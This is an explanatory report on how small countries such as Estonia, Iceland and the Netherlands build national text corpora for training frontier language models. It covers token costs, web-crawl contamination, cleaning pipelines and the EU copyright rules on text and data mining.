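# National language datasets for frontier AI models: what small countries can contribute and what it changes

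## Why general models are weaker in small languages

A national language dataset is a large body of text that a government or public institute gathers, cleans and licenses so that AI developers can train on it. These are mainly developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Iceland and Estonia have both offered text to American AI companies. About 350,000 people speak Icelandic and about 1.3 million speak Estonian. Both are small languages, which research papers usually call "low-resource languages", meaning that they have few speakers and therefore little digital text. General models can handle such languages, some of them well, but they tend to do worse in them than in English because of how developers build the models.

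### How a model picks up a language

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. A tokeniser, a fixed scheme that the developer chooses before training, splits text into these tokens, and the choice affects how many tokens a word becomes. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared how six tokenisers split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility". Google's Gemma 2 splits it into four tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 splits it into nine.

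Training begins with pretraining. The developer assembles a corpus, a body of text prepared for study or training, and the model practises predicting the next token in it. The developer's software adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. The model learns grammar, vocabulary and most of its factual knowledge at this stage. Post-training then uses examples and feedback to shape how the model answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both stages. The company pretrained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and merged them into one.

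Post-training can also improve a model's command of a language. OpenAI's first work with Iceland was to train GPT-4 on ideal Icelandic prompts and answers, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that post-training in more languages brought the largest gains to small languages. However, its experiments tested mathematical reasoning and calls to software tools, which require little command of grammar. Models learn most of a language during pretraining, where the amount of data matters.

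Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to find out how a model's error in one language depends on what it has read. Their formula is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text in the language, N is the number of parameters, and D is the effective amount of text. E is the floor below which the loss cannot fall, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. D is the sum of the text in the language itself, at full weight, the text in a few chosen languages, each at its own weight, and all other text, at a single shared weight. When D included only the language's own text, the formula fitted multilingual models moderately (an R² of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit) and failed altogether on the largest ones. Including the other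 languages raised the R² to 0.98.

A model also uses what it learns from other languages, an effect known as cross-lingual transfer. Longpre and colleagues found more transfer between languages that share a script or a family, such as Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Icelandic, which like English is a Germanic language in Latin script, should therefore benefit more easily from transfer than Estonian, whose nearest sizeable relative is Finnish, with about 5.5 million speakers.

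Repeating text does not make up for a shortage of it. In the formula, each further pass over the same text adds less than the one before, and the total levels off at a fixed multiple of the unique text, no matter how many passes the developer makes. These diminishing returns already appeared in the experiments with Hindi and Swahili. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so the exact constants may not carry over to frontier models.

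Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play dialogue games in 30 languages. For the seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, scores rose with the amount of crawled web text in each language (rank correlation 0.72). For the two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation was close to zero, and both did well in Estonian. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that parity is achievable for small languages, though not from public crawls alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published what they used beyond those crawls. The games reward following rules and reaching a goal, so a model can score well in clumsy Estonian.

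### The size of a national corpus

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best-documented models of 2025, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Five years earlier, GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. By comparison, a national corpus holds a few billion words; Estonia's had 3.8 billion in 2023, according to *Small Languages, Big Models* (Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik, 2026).

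At an assumed 2.5 tokens a word, 8 billion words of Estonian, about twice that amount, would make 20 billion tokens. That is 0.14% of a training run of 14 trillion tokens and 0.06% of a run of 36 trillion. The assumption may be slightly low, since Ovcharov measured an average of 2.78 tokens per Estonian word across six tokenisers, ranging from 2.40 in the best to 3.08 in the worst. At 2.78, the share of the 14 trillion token run rises only to 0.16%.

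Estonian text may be only 0.1% of the training data, but it counts fully towards learning Estonian, while most of the other 99.9% counts for less. A more useful comparison is with the Estonian text that developers can already get. Hakimov and colleagues found roughly 35 trillion words of English in two large open web corpora, but fewer than 30 billion of Estonian and under 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. Eight billion words would therefore add more than a quarter to the crawled Estonian, provided that none of it was already on the web.

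A developer could not train on equal amounts of text in every language, because small languages do not have enough of it. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese models. An equal split would require about 300 billion tokens per language, but all the crawled Estonian text comes to less than 85 billion.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give the shares of pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many training corpora derive: English 41%, Finnish 0.37%, Icelandic 0.038%, Maltese 0.003%. Across 29 languages, the quality of models' translations rose with the logarithm of this share (r = 0.86). If the relation is logarithmic, a tenfold increase brings the same gain wherever it starts, so a language with a very small share could gain a lot from an amount of text that would make almost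 no difference to English. The correlation does not prove that adding text would have this effect, because languages with a large web presence also get more attention from developers in other ways.

### Three deficits

The shortage of text affects a model's grammar, its knowledge of the country and its cost. These are best considered separately, because a model can do well on one and poorly on another, and more text does not improve all three equally.

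Frontier models now write fluently in many small languages, but their grasp of the rules can still be unsure. Burkert and colleagues give the Finnish sentence *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen*, "We were supposed to go to Thailand." The last word has the wrong case ending and should be *Thaimaahan*, but three out of five models accepted the sentence. It comes from a pool that linguists wrote for a test with 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, including English. Half the test sentences are faulty. The best of more than 50 models scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test is deliberately hard, because the linguists kept only sentences that had already fooled at least two of those five models. It therefore shows where models fail, but not how often a Finn will meet such an error in ordinary use.

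Transfer from a larger related language helps a model get started in a smaller one, but it can also carry over the larger language's patterns. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found in *MameLoshnLM* that general models often write an overly German kind of Yiddish.

Knowledge of a country is separate from command of its language. A model could decline every Icelandic noun correctly and still invent the outcome of an Icelandic court case. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a public leaderboard on which Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, measures the two abilities separately. In one test, a model inflects 300 adjective-noun pairs in all four cases and both numbers. In another, it answers about 1,900 questions drawn from the Icelandic Wikipedia, so even this test covers only facts that are already online. Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik give a much cruder measure,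 reporting that as many as 63% of Estonian users get incorrect or distorted answers from the most popular models. They do not explain how anyone counted this, and English speakers get wrong answers too.

Cost and speed remain a problem even when the answer is perfect. Developers fit a tokeniser's vocabulary to the text they have, most of it English, so the tokeniser tends to keep English words whole and split words in other languages into pieces. Ovcharov found 1.23 tokens per English word and 2.78 per Estonian word in parallel texts. Providers charge by the token, models produce tokens one after another, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. An Estonian user therefore pays more, waits longer and reaches that limit sooner.

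The extra cost of using a model in a small language does not depend only on how many tokens each word takes. Playing the full set of games with GPT-5.4 cost Hakimov and colleagues $24.70 in English and $31.10 in Estonian. That 26% difference is far smaller than the ratio of tokens per word would imply, presumably in part because one inflected Estonian word can express what takes several words in English. Irish cost $53.80, although its words split into fewer tokens than Estonian words do, so the tokeniser cannot explain all of the difference in cost. Where the tokeniser is the cause, the developer has to change it, because supplying more text will not fix the problem in an existing model.

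### What web crawls contain

A developer who wants text in a small language will normally start with a web crawl, a mass download of public pages. Such crawls contain little text in these languages, as the figures above show, and a good part of the text labelled as being in them is something else.

Software has to guess the language of each web page, and it guesses badly for many languages with little text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked speakers to label web text in 109 languages, then tested eight language identifiers on it. They concluded that earlier tests had overstated the software's accuracy for many languages. One cause is that identifiers have often learned rare languages from religious texts, which have little in common with a web forum or a shop page.

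Katz and colleagues worked out the combined effect for Yiddish in mC4, a large multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. Only 42.2% of the pages labelled Yiddish were genuine Yiddish from known sources. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script, and at least 29.8% were machine-translated, typically from websites automatically translated into many languages.

Yiddish is an extreme case, and newer corpora are filtered more heavily. One of these, FineWeb2, has 26.5 million documents in Slovak, a language with five million speakers. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited them with an AI agent and a native speaker. The Czech or mixed text they could identify among the documents labelled Slovak was a fraction of 1%. But they found that a machine-generated content farm had passed every filter. It contributed 1.4 million documents, which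 were 5.3% of the Slovak documents and contained 12.3% of the words. In one crawl from 2023, it accounted for 38.7% of the Slovak documents. The native speaker checked 19 of the farm's pages without knowing where they came from and judged about three-quarters of them defective. The sample is small, but the farm is so large that even a much lower rate would mean many defective documents.

Better filters may not keep machine-translated text out of training data. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 to tell machine translation from human translation. Without examples, the models identified between 14% and 46% of the machine-translated sentences in Afrikaans and Swahili. Smaller classifiers that the researchers trained for this task did well on familiar material but missed much more on new subjects and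 new translation systems. Detection improved with longer passages. Better translations were harder to spot, so filters remove the worst ones and let the fluent ones through. A model can then learn the patterns of translated text as if they were native usage.

Strict filtering also removes text, and small languages have the least to spare. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs warns that crawls of smaller languages often need aggressive filtering, and recommends that language communities build and clean their own. Much of the better text is not in the crawls. Katz and colleagues took 723 million words for their Yiddish corpus from some 12,000 digitised books, more than twice the number of words that mC4 labels as Yiddish. Once cleaned and released, such text is close to a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Companies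 have little reason to prepare it themselves for a market of a few hundred thousand speakers, so governments that fear for their languages have begun to prepare it and offer it to them.

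## Which texts a small country holds and how they become training data

Governments mainly offer developers text that institutions already collect. National libraries usually hold the most because publishers must give them a copy of what they publish, a requirement called legal deposit. Parliaments, courts, ministries, universities, archives and broadcasters hold the rest. Web crawlers can already reach some of this text, and cleaning removes more of it, so a country can add less than the size of its collections suggests.

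### What the institutions hold

Books are the clearest case of text that crawlers miss. The National Library of Norway began to digitise its collection in 2005, and more than 150 of its staff now work on this. Brygfjeld (2025) reports in *A National Library, Language Models and Recilience* that the library has digitised 95% of its books but makes only 49% available to everyone, presumably because most of the rest are still in copyright. Some developers have used pirated books instead. Langlais and colleagues mention Books3, a collection used to train numerous models before a copyright complaint led to its removal. Such collections probably contain few books in Estonian or Icelandic.

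Even books that are out of copyright can be hard to get. Many have never been digitised, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025). Google scanned a large share of the world's digitised books in partnership with libraries, but it does not give unrestricted bulk access even to those it considers free of copyright.

Newspapers are more accessible. Norway's library has digitised 85% of them and makes 79% available. A crawler can also collect free articles from news sites. However, Common Crawl does not go behind paywalls, and newspapers had no websites before the 1990s.

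Public bodies produce a lot of text, much of it in local government. The Dutch case is well documented, although Dutch has many more speakers than Icelandic or Estonian. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs funds a language model, GPT-NL. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens assembled to train it, which anyone may use, including for commercial models. Municipal council documents make up 14.1 billion of these, more than ten times as much as national parliament documents (1.3 billion). Government announcements add 2.8 billion, other government documents 2.6 billion and court rulings 2.3 billion. These five sources supply 63% of the Dutch text.

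Crawlers can reach most documents from public bodies, which publish them online. But many are PDF files, and the usual pipelines extract text only from ordinary web pages. These pipelines often collect the abstract of a scientific paper but miss the paper itself, and the same is likely to happen with theses in university repositories. This is one reason Langlais and colleagues found so little overlap between web corpora and Common Corpus, their collection of about two trillion tokens, all out of copyright or under open licences. In the 1,000 largest domains of FineWeb, an English web corpus, less than 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus.

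Developers can now get much of the PDF text too. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released FinePDFs, which contains about three trillion tokens from PDF files found by Common Crawl. It includes 47.1 billion tokens of Dutch, 11.8 billion of Norwegian Bokmål (the more common written form of Norwegian), 4.2 billion of Icelandic and 3.6 billion of Estonian. The council documents in Van Oort and colleagues' Dutch text are probably in at least one other pretraining corpus, because anyone can download them, although the paper describes the text as absent from all others.

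A government can save developers work by collecting its own publications thoroughly. The National Library of Norway's *Målfrid 2026* (2026) contains about 2.6 billion tokens from 720 domains of state institutions, which the library crawled between December 2025 and January 2026. It includes web pages, Word files and PDFs, with some text in three Sami languages. A developer could have crawled the same sites, so the corpus is useful mainly because it is complete and its origin is known.

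A text crawler cannot collect recorded speech until someone transcribes it. Broadcasters and parliaments have years of recordings, but institutions have digitised less of this material than of print. Norway's library, for example, has digitised 22% of its moving images.

National web archives probably overlap the most with the text developers already have. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus covering close to 200 languages, built from 7.2 petabytes of web archives. These include crawls from 2012 to 2020 by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, so they preserve many pages that have since disappeared. A national archive can add pages that these crawls missed.

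### How much of the text is new to developers

By November 2025 the Estonian Language Institute had collected 8.03 billion words towards a target of 15 billion, according to *Advancing Language Resources* (Aedmaa and Uiboaed, 2025). The institute counts the national corpus, which had 3.8 billion words in 2023, towards this target, along with web data and material from the national library and the national archive.

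*Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025) measures three open web corpora, using Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser for all three. The table gives their sizes in billions of tokens.

| Web corpus | Estonian | Icelandic | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 53.5 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 12.3 | 3.8 | 42.1 |
| MADLAD-400 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 22.4 |

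The three corpora share many pages, so the catalogue uses the largest count for each language, rather than the sum, as a cautious measure of the available text. For Estonian, that count is 14.3 billion tokens, or between 5 and 6 billion words at the 2.4 to 2.8 tokens per word that Ovcharov's measurements suggest.

Hakimov and colleagues gave a much higher figure for crawled Estonian, almost 30 billion words, but they added two corpora together and may have counted tokens rather than words. If the catalogue is right, the Estonian collection is larger than any of these cleaned web corpora and would add more than a quarter to the crawled text. However, some of the collection comes from the web, and developers will already have much of that part.

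In an interview reported in ERR News' *EKI*, Arvi Tavast, the director of the Estonian Language Institute, said that large developers have probably processed much more Estonian than the institute's national corpus contains. He is very likely right. The Estonian part of FineWeb2 alone, even after filtering, is larger than the 3.8 billion words the corpus held in 2023. Developers also run their own crawls and buy text, though they do not publish how much Estonian they have.

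A developer may have more Estonian text than the institute and still lack a particular novel. Tavast estimates that about 60% of the national corpus comes from the media, and the rest includes EU legislation, forum comments, academic papers and fiction. News, legislation and forum posts are mostly online, so developers probably already have them. Scanned books and archive documents are more likely to be new to them. The institute could measure the overlap by comparing its documents with the open web corpora and counting the matches, though this would miss whatever developers have collected privately.

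The amount of usable text grows more slowly than the amount of crawled data. HPLT 3.0 draws on almost five times as much raw Common Crawl data as HPLT 2.0, but its Norwegian part grew by only about a quarter, from 42 to 52 billion tokens. Stricter removal of duplicates explains some of this difference, but much of the extra data also repeated text that HPLT 2.0 already had. PDF files may offer as much Icelandic text as web pages do. FinePDFs has 4.2 billion Icelandic tokens and FineWeb2 has 3.9 billion, although the two counts may use different tokenisers.

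### From scanned pages to usable text

Raw text needs several rounds of processing before a developer can train on it. For GPT-NL, van Oort and colleagues handle each collection separately. They first run a sample through software that normalises the text, detects its language and applies quality rules. Each text gets scores for five languages and for 11 other properties, such as the number of duplicate lines. People read examples close to the cut-off scores and adjust the cut-offs for that collection. The team then processes the whole collection and removes personal data, harmful language and duplicates. A collection can still fail a final review. Those that pass get a risk rating, and the riskier ones generally appear less often in the model's training.

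Scanned documents go through text recognition first. Faded print and old typefaces lead to misread letters, and some pages have too many errors to correct. Van Oort and colleagues dropped documents with poor recognition scores from a collection they had digitised for the Utrecht archive. Langlais and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to correct recognition errors. It usually stays close to the original, but it can rewrite passages that are badly damaged. Hugging Face found that RolmOCR, the recognition model it used for scanned files, often invented text on pages that had little or none. It used another model to find and discard these pages.

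Such errors are harder to spot than the gibberish older software produces, because they read well. The danger is probably greater in small languages. For example, a model with a weak command of Estonian could "correct" a rare but valid word form into a common one that does not fit.

Language identification matters less for a library, whose catalogue usually records the language of each book, than for text from the web. The software gives every document a confidence score, and someone has to decide how low a score to accept. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, set a separate threshold for each language:

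$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \mathrm{Med}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}$$

The threshold is the median score of all documents that the software assigned to the language, minus one standard deviation, but it never falls below 0.3 or rises above 0.9. If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. In Swahili, where scores tend to be low, a threshold of about 0.3 gave the best models, although it removed almost 65% of the documents.

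A threshold does not help if the identifier has no label for a language. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers check samples in 23 languages. An estimated 66% to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, because the identifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script. Of those labelled Norwegian Bokmål, at most 3% were in another language. Thresholds can also wrongly exclude dialects. Dutch dialects may get a lower score for Dutch than standard text does, so a uniform threshold would remove more of them. This is one reason van Oort and colleagues adjust the thresholds by hand.

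Quality filters then check for signs of bad text, such as heavy repetition, unusual word lengths or too few lines that end in punctuation. Cleaning reduced HPLT's Faroese web text, for example, from 166 million words to 93 million, and from about 773,000 documents to 240,000. But the removed text averaged fewer than five words per segment (roughly a paragraph), while the remaining text averaged more than 20, so much of what was lost was probably menus, headings and list items. The Faroese part of FineWeb2, *FineWeb-2-fao* (2025), has about 95 million words. Two teams using different methods arrived at nearly the same amount, so there may not be much more usable Faroese on the open web.

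Even after filtering, speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 found leftover menus, cut-off text and similar faults in an estimated 12% to 20% of the Norwegian Bokmål documents. Annotators also disagree about what counts as bad text. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the documents as unnatural, while another marked only 1%.

Penedo and colleagues trained small models with and without each processing step and compared their test scores, rather than relying on such judgements. They did this in nine languages, including Arabic, French, Swahili and Turkish, and then applied the pipeline to more than 1,000. Estonian, Icelandic and Norwegian were not among the nine, so the team inferred their settings from other languages. A national institute that knows its language could test these settings directly.

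Duplicates need removing because they waste training time and give some texts too much weight. Penedo and colleagues use a method called MinHash, which finds documents that are similar without being identical. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. Suppose that two documents have a proportion s of all their sequences in common. Each pair of numbers then matches with probability s, and the software treats the documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

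$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The method catches about 92% of pairs that share 80% of their sequences, but only about 5% of pairs that share half. This is useful for official text such as Dutch court rulings, which often have the same headings and similar opening and closing phrases. The method would keep most of them as long as the rest of the text differed.

The amount of duplicate text left in a corpus also depends on where one looks for it. HPLT 2.0 removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that several crawls had visited could appear several times. HPLT 3.0 compares documents across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese. The average share of unique segments rose from 52% to 73%, and the increase was generally larger in small and medium-sized languages. The Dutch corpus has a weakness similar to that of HPLT 2.0. Van Oort and colleagues did not compare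 their collections with one another, so the same government document may appear in three of them. The count of 36.4 billion tokens therefore overstates the amount of distinct text by an unknown margin.

Removing every duplicate is not always best. Penedo and colleagues found that the benefit varied greatly between languages. They recorded how many copies each document had and used that count, along with signs of quality, to choose which documents to repeat in training. This improved results even in languages where removing duplicates had helped little.

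Software also has to find personal data, and it can both miss some and replace harmless information. With its standard settings, the tool that Langlais and colleagues used recognised only 55% to 60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write them in so many ways. Extra search patterns raised this to 85%. They replaced the numbers with invented ones of the same form so that the sentences would look natural. Van Oort and colleagues checked 100 documents by hand and found no personal data that their software had missed, though it had wrongly replaced some harmless information. With a sample that small, the software could still be missing personal data in up to about 3% of all documents.

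### Licences, metadata and release

The biggest loss in the Dutch corpus came from unclear licensing, not from language or quality. For its web part, van Oort and colleagues started with 2.76 billion Dutch tokens from seven crawls, all from pages with a Creative Commons licence somewhere on them, a standard licence that lets others reuse a work. But the licence may apply only to a photograph or a set of icons, and Baack and colleagues note that no software can reliably tell which part of a page a licence covers.

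The Dutch team therefore kept only sites with a suitable licence in the header or footer, and checked the licences of the largest sites by hand. It excluded licences that forbid commercial use and licences that require others to share the results on the same terms. The second rule excluded Wikipedia. This left 37 million words, less than 2% of the original amount. Many of the lost pages may have been usable, but the team could not confirm this with reasonable effort.

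A library or ministry that records the licence, author and date of each document from the start avoids much of this loss. Publishing how the corpus was built also helps. Baack and colleagues call a dataset replicable if outsiders could build a very similar one from its documentation. They count it as fully open only if anyone can also download it and reuse all of its contents.

If authors can withdraw their works at any time, two developers who download the corpus a month apart may get different texts. Numbered versions make these changes visible. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of FinePDFs available, which helps researchers repeat experiments, but a text removed from the latest version may still be in an older one.

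Some corpora are harder to obtain than they need to be. The National Library of Estonia's *Public corpus* contains 526 million tokens from books, newspapers, journals and other publications, in Estonian and smaller related languages. Users have to write to the library for a copy because it considers the corpus too large to share online. That much text would fit into a few gigabytes, while some 50 terabytes of HPLT 3.0 can be downloaded normally.

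Strict licensing also affected the content of the finished Dutch corpus. Of its 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, 7.5 billion are synthetic. Most of these (6.2 billion) are machine translations of English and Spanish video transcripts, a kind of text other teams try to filter out. The remaining 1.3 billion are sentences that software generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and that a language model then rephrased. Van Oort and colleagues found the rephrased sentences less repetitive than the originals but still worse than human writing.

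About 80% of the remaining 28.9 billion tokens come from councils, government, parliament and the courts. The works from the archives are at least 100 years old. A model trained only on this corpus would handle official Dutch well but would have been trained on little recent journalism or fiction. GPT-NL therefore also trains on about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, under agreements that do not allow this data to be released. The National Library of Norway has run training experiments to find out how much copyrighted books and newspapers contribute.

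### Data that a country can create

Each word in Estonia's national corpus also has tags for its word class and its role in the sentence. ERR News quotes Tavast as saying that language technology used to depend on such annotation, but large models now learn from raw text. To predict text well, a model has to learn the patterns that the tags describe. Developers therefore have little use for the tags in pretraining, although linguists still need them.

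Developers can still use labels for whole documents to choose what to train on. HPLT 3.0 includes a quality score for every document and, in 104 languages, a label for its type, such as a news report or a text meant to sell something. Oepen and colleagues found that training on higher-scoring documents can improve a model.

Post-training requires examples in which a user asks for something and receives a good answer. Archives contain few of these, and Common Corpus contains none. Someone has to write them, as Icelanders did when OpenAI trained GPT-4 on example answers in Icelandic. Translating English examples would be cheaper, but the translations could keep English phrasing and assumptions about life in English-speaking countries. A country that writes its own examples can cover topics that foreign developers are unlikely to think of, such as how to apply for a local benefit or address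 an official politely.

Test questions written by native speakers are scarce too. Penedo and colleagues examined 197 tests in their nine languages and found only 84 that gave a clear signal early in training. They note that many tests in languages other than English are machine translations, some with English words left in the questions. In Estonia, the University of Tartu and Tallinn University of Technology have published a set of Estonian tests, and a public leaderboard compares models on Estonian tasks. Aedmaa and Uiboaed want such tests to cover dialects, culture and local knowledge as well as grammar. People who prepare a corpus also need good tests to tell whether a new filter has improved the text or only shortened it.

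Public institutions can also help fill the gap in transcribed speech recordings. Portail Open Data's *Giving Luxembourgish a Voice in the Digital World* (2026) describes a release that year by Luxembourg's state language centre, which includes 60 hours of transcribed speech from news broadcasts, parliamentary debates, podcasts and other sources. At 150 words a minute, that is only about 540,000 words, far too few to matter in pretraining, but speech recognition software can learn from recordings paired with text. The centre published two versions of the transcripts, one with every hesitation and repetition and a tidier one closer to written Luxembourgish.

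It also paid professional translators to put 150,000 words of Luxembourgish into English, French and German. The source texts include dictionary examples, news articles and parliamentary debates, all either free of copyright or used with explicit permission. The centre offers its data to students, start-ups and multinational companies on the same terms.

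## What copyright and data-protection law allows

To train on a text, a developer has to copy it into a dataset, format it and process it, as the academic blog Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying, so the developer needs their permission or a legal exception. In the EU, these exceptions come from a 2019 copyright directive, which member states have to write into their own laws. EU directives apply to Iceland and Norway, which are outside the EU, only through the European Economic Area agreement.

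### Two exceptions for text and data mining

The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Articles 3 and 4 both permit copying for this purpose without the rights holder's consent, but on different terms.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries and archives | Anyone, including companies |
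| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access | The institution must have lawful access to the work | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| Opt-out | None | Rights holders can exclude their works |
| Contracts | A contract cannot remove the exception | A contract can remove it |
| Keeping copies | In secure storage, for research and for checking its results | For as long as the mining requires |

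Rights holders can opt out under Article 4 by expressly declaring that others may not mine a work. For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to do this. Many websites use robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers should avoid.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether training a language model counts as text and data mining. The directive dates from 2019, before chatbots were widely used, and its definition of mining does not mention training. The Estonian Actors' Association's public notice, *Text and Data Mining Reservation*, calls the point debatable and opts out in case training does count.

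### Whether a library may pass its corpus to a company

A national library might build a corpus from its legal-deposit copies and want to give it to a company that trains frontier models. Estonia has already offered its national corpus to Meta.

The library can build the corpus under Article 3 because it is a cultural heritage institution with lawful access to the copies. Publishers cannot opt out as long as the purpose is scientific research. But the library probably cannot pass on works still in copyright, since Article 3 permits copying but not distribution, and the library may keep its copies only for research. The directive's preamble allows such institutions to work with private partners, so a company could supply software for the library's research, but this does not entitle the company to a copy for its own product.

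The company would need an exception for its own copying. Only Article 4 is open to it, so it would have to leave out every work whose rightsholder has opted out. Even for the remaining works, the library's legal position is uncertain, because Article 4, too, covers copying but not distribution.

For pages on the open web, a library could instead give the company a list of addresses, and the company could make its own copies. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of links to images, which companies used to train image generators. A photographer sued over the copies LAION had made while building the dataset. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the research exception covered those copies, even though companies also used the dataset. A list of links would not work for books that exist only on paper and in the library's scans.

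The law is therefore strictest about scanned books and newspapers still in copyright, the text that developers are least likely to have. A library can freely pass on works whose copyright has expired, as well as legislation and court decisions, which Estonian copyright does not cover. It needs permission for everything else, for example through a licence like the one Norway has negotiated.

A library could also train a model itself under Article 3 and publish the model instead of the text. Whether this is lawful depends partly on whether the model contains copies of its training data. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors. The court agreed with GEMA, the collecting society that sued, that the models had memorised and reproduced the lyrics. On that reasoning,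 a library could infringe copyright by publishing a model that has memorised protected text, even if the training itself was lawful. Removing duplicates from the corpus lowers this risk, because models memorise repeated text more readily.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

Like Company v Google is the first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. The company relies on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

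*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's one example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary in Hungarian, Gemini mentioned a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

The Hungarian court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, called both training questions hypothetical and advised the Court not to answer them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 2026). There is no evidence that Google trained on these articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers'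 right would not cover it anyway.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses training for completeness, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. He concludes that training involves copying protected works, and that the exception in Article 4 generally permits it. This reading also passes copyright law's three-step test, which requires that an exception apply only to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably harm the rights holder.

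Two conditions remain, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). The developer must have lawful access, which rules out using obvious pirate sites or bypassing technical barriers. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out, and even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

A crawler may well interpret terms of use less reliably in a small language such as Estonian than in English, so the same sentence could be a valid opt-out in one language and not in the other. A publisher who wants to be certain should use robots.txt. The Estonian actors' notice has another weakness, because it appears on the association's own website and a crawler that finds a recording elsewhere will not read it. But the association does require its licensees to attach a machine-readable notice when they publish a performance.

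Szpunar suggests that rights holders check whether a developer has respected an opt-out by using the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of large models. But a summary of trillions of tokens may not mention a small newspaper.

The part of the opinion that Szpunar considers relevant to the case is about chatbot answers. Gemini can retrieve a news article while answering a question, and Szpunar thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or a block on crawlers, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use, so a chatbot could lawfully report local news that was not in its training data, provided it puts the facts in its own words. According to Rijo, Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

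Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. An Estonian publisher is probably in a weaker position than most, since a developer can do without the publisher's articles with almost no effect on the model in other languages. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could lead to an economy of licences in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service, while creators still lack a say and a fair share of the revenue.

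An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, though the Court often follows it. The judges had begun deliberating but had not ruled by late November 2026. If they follow Szpunar's advice, their judgment will not address training, and his reading of Article 4 will remain influential but not binding.

### Training outside the EU

The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and they can train wherever they have data centres. A country's copyright law normally applies to acts within its territory. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that training abroad would therefore be governed by the copyright rules of the country where it takes place, even if the company later released the model in Europe.

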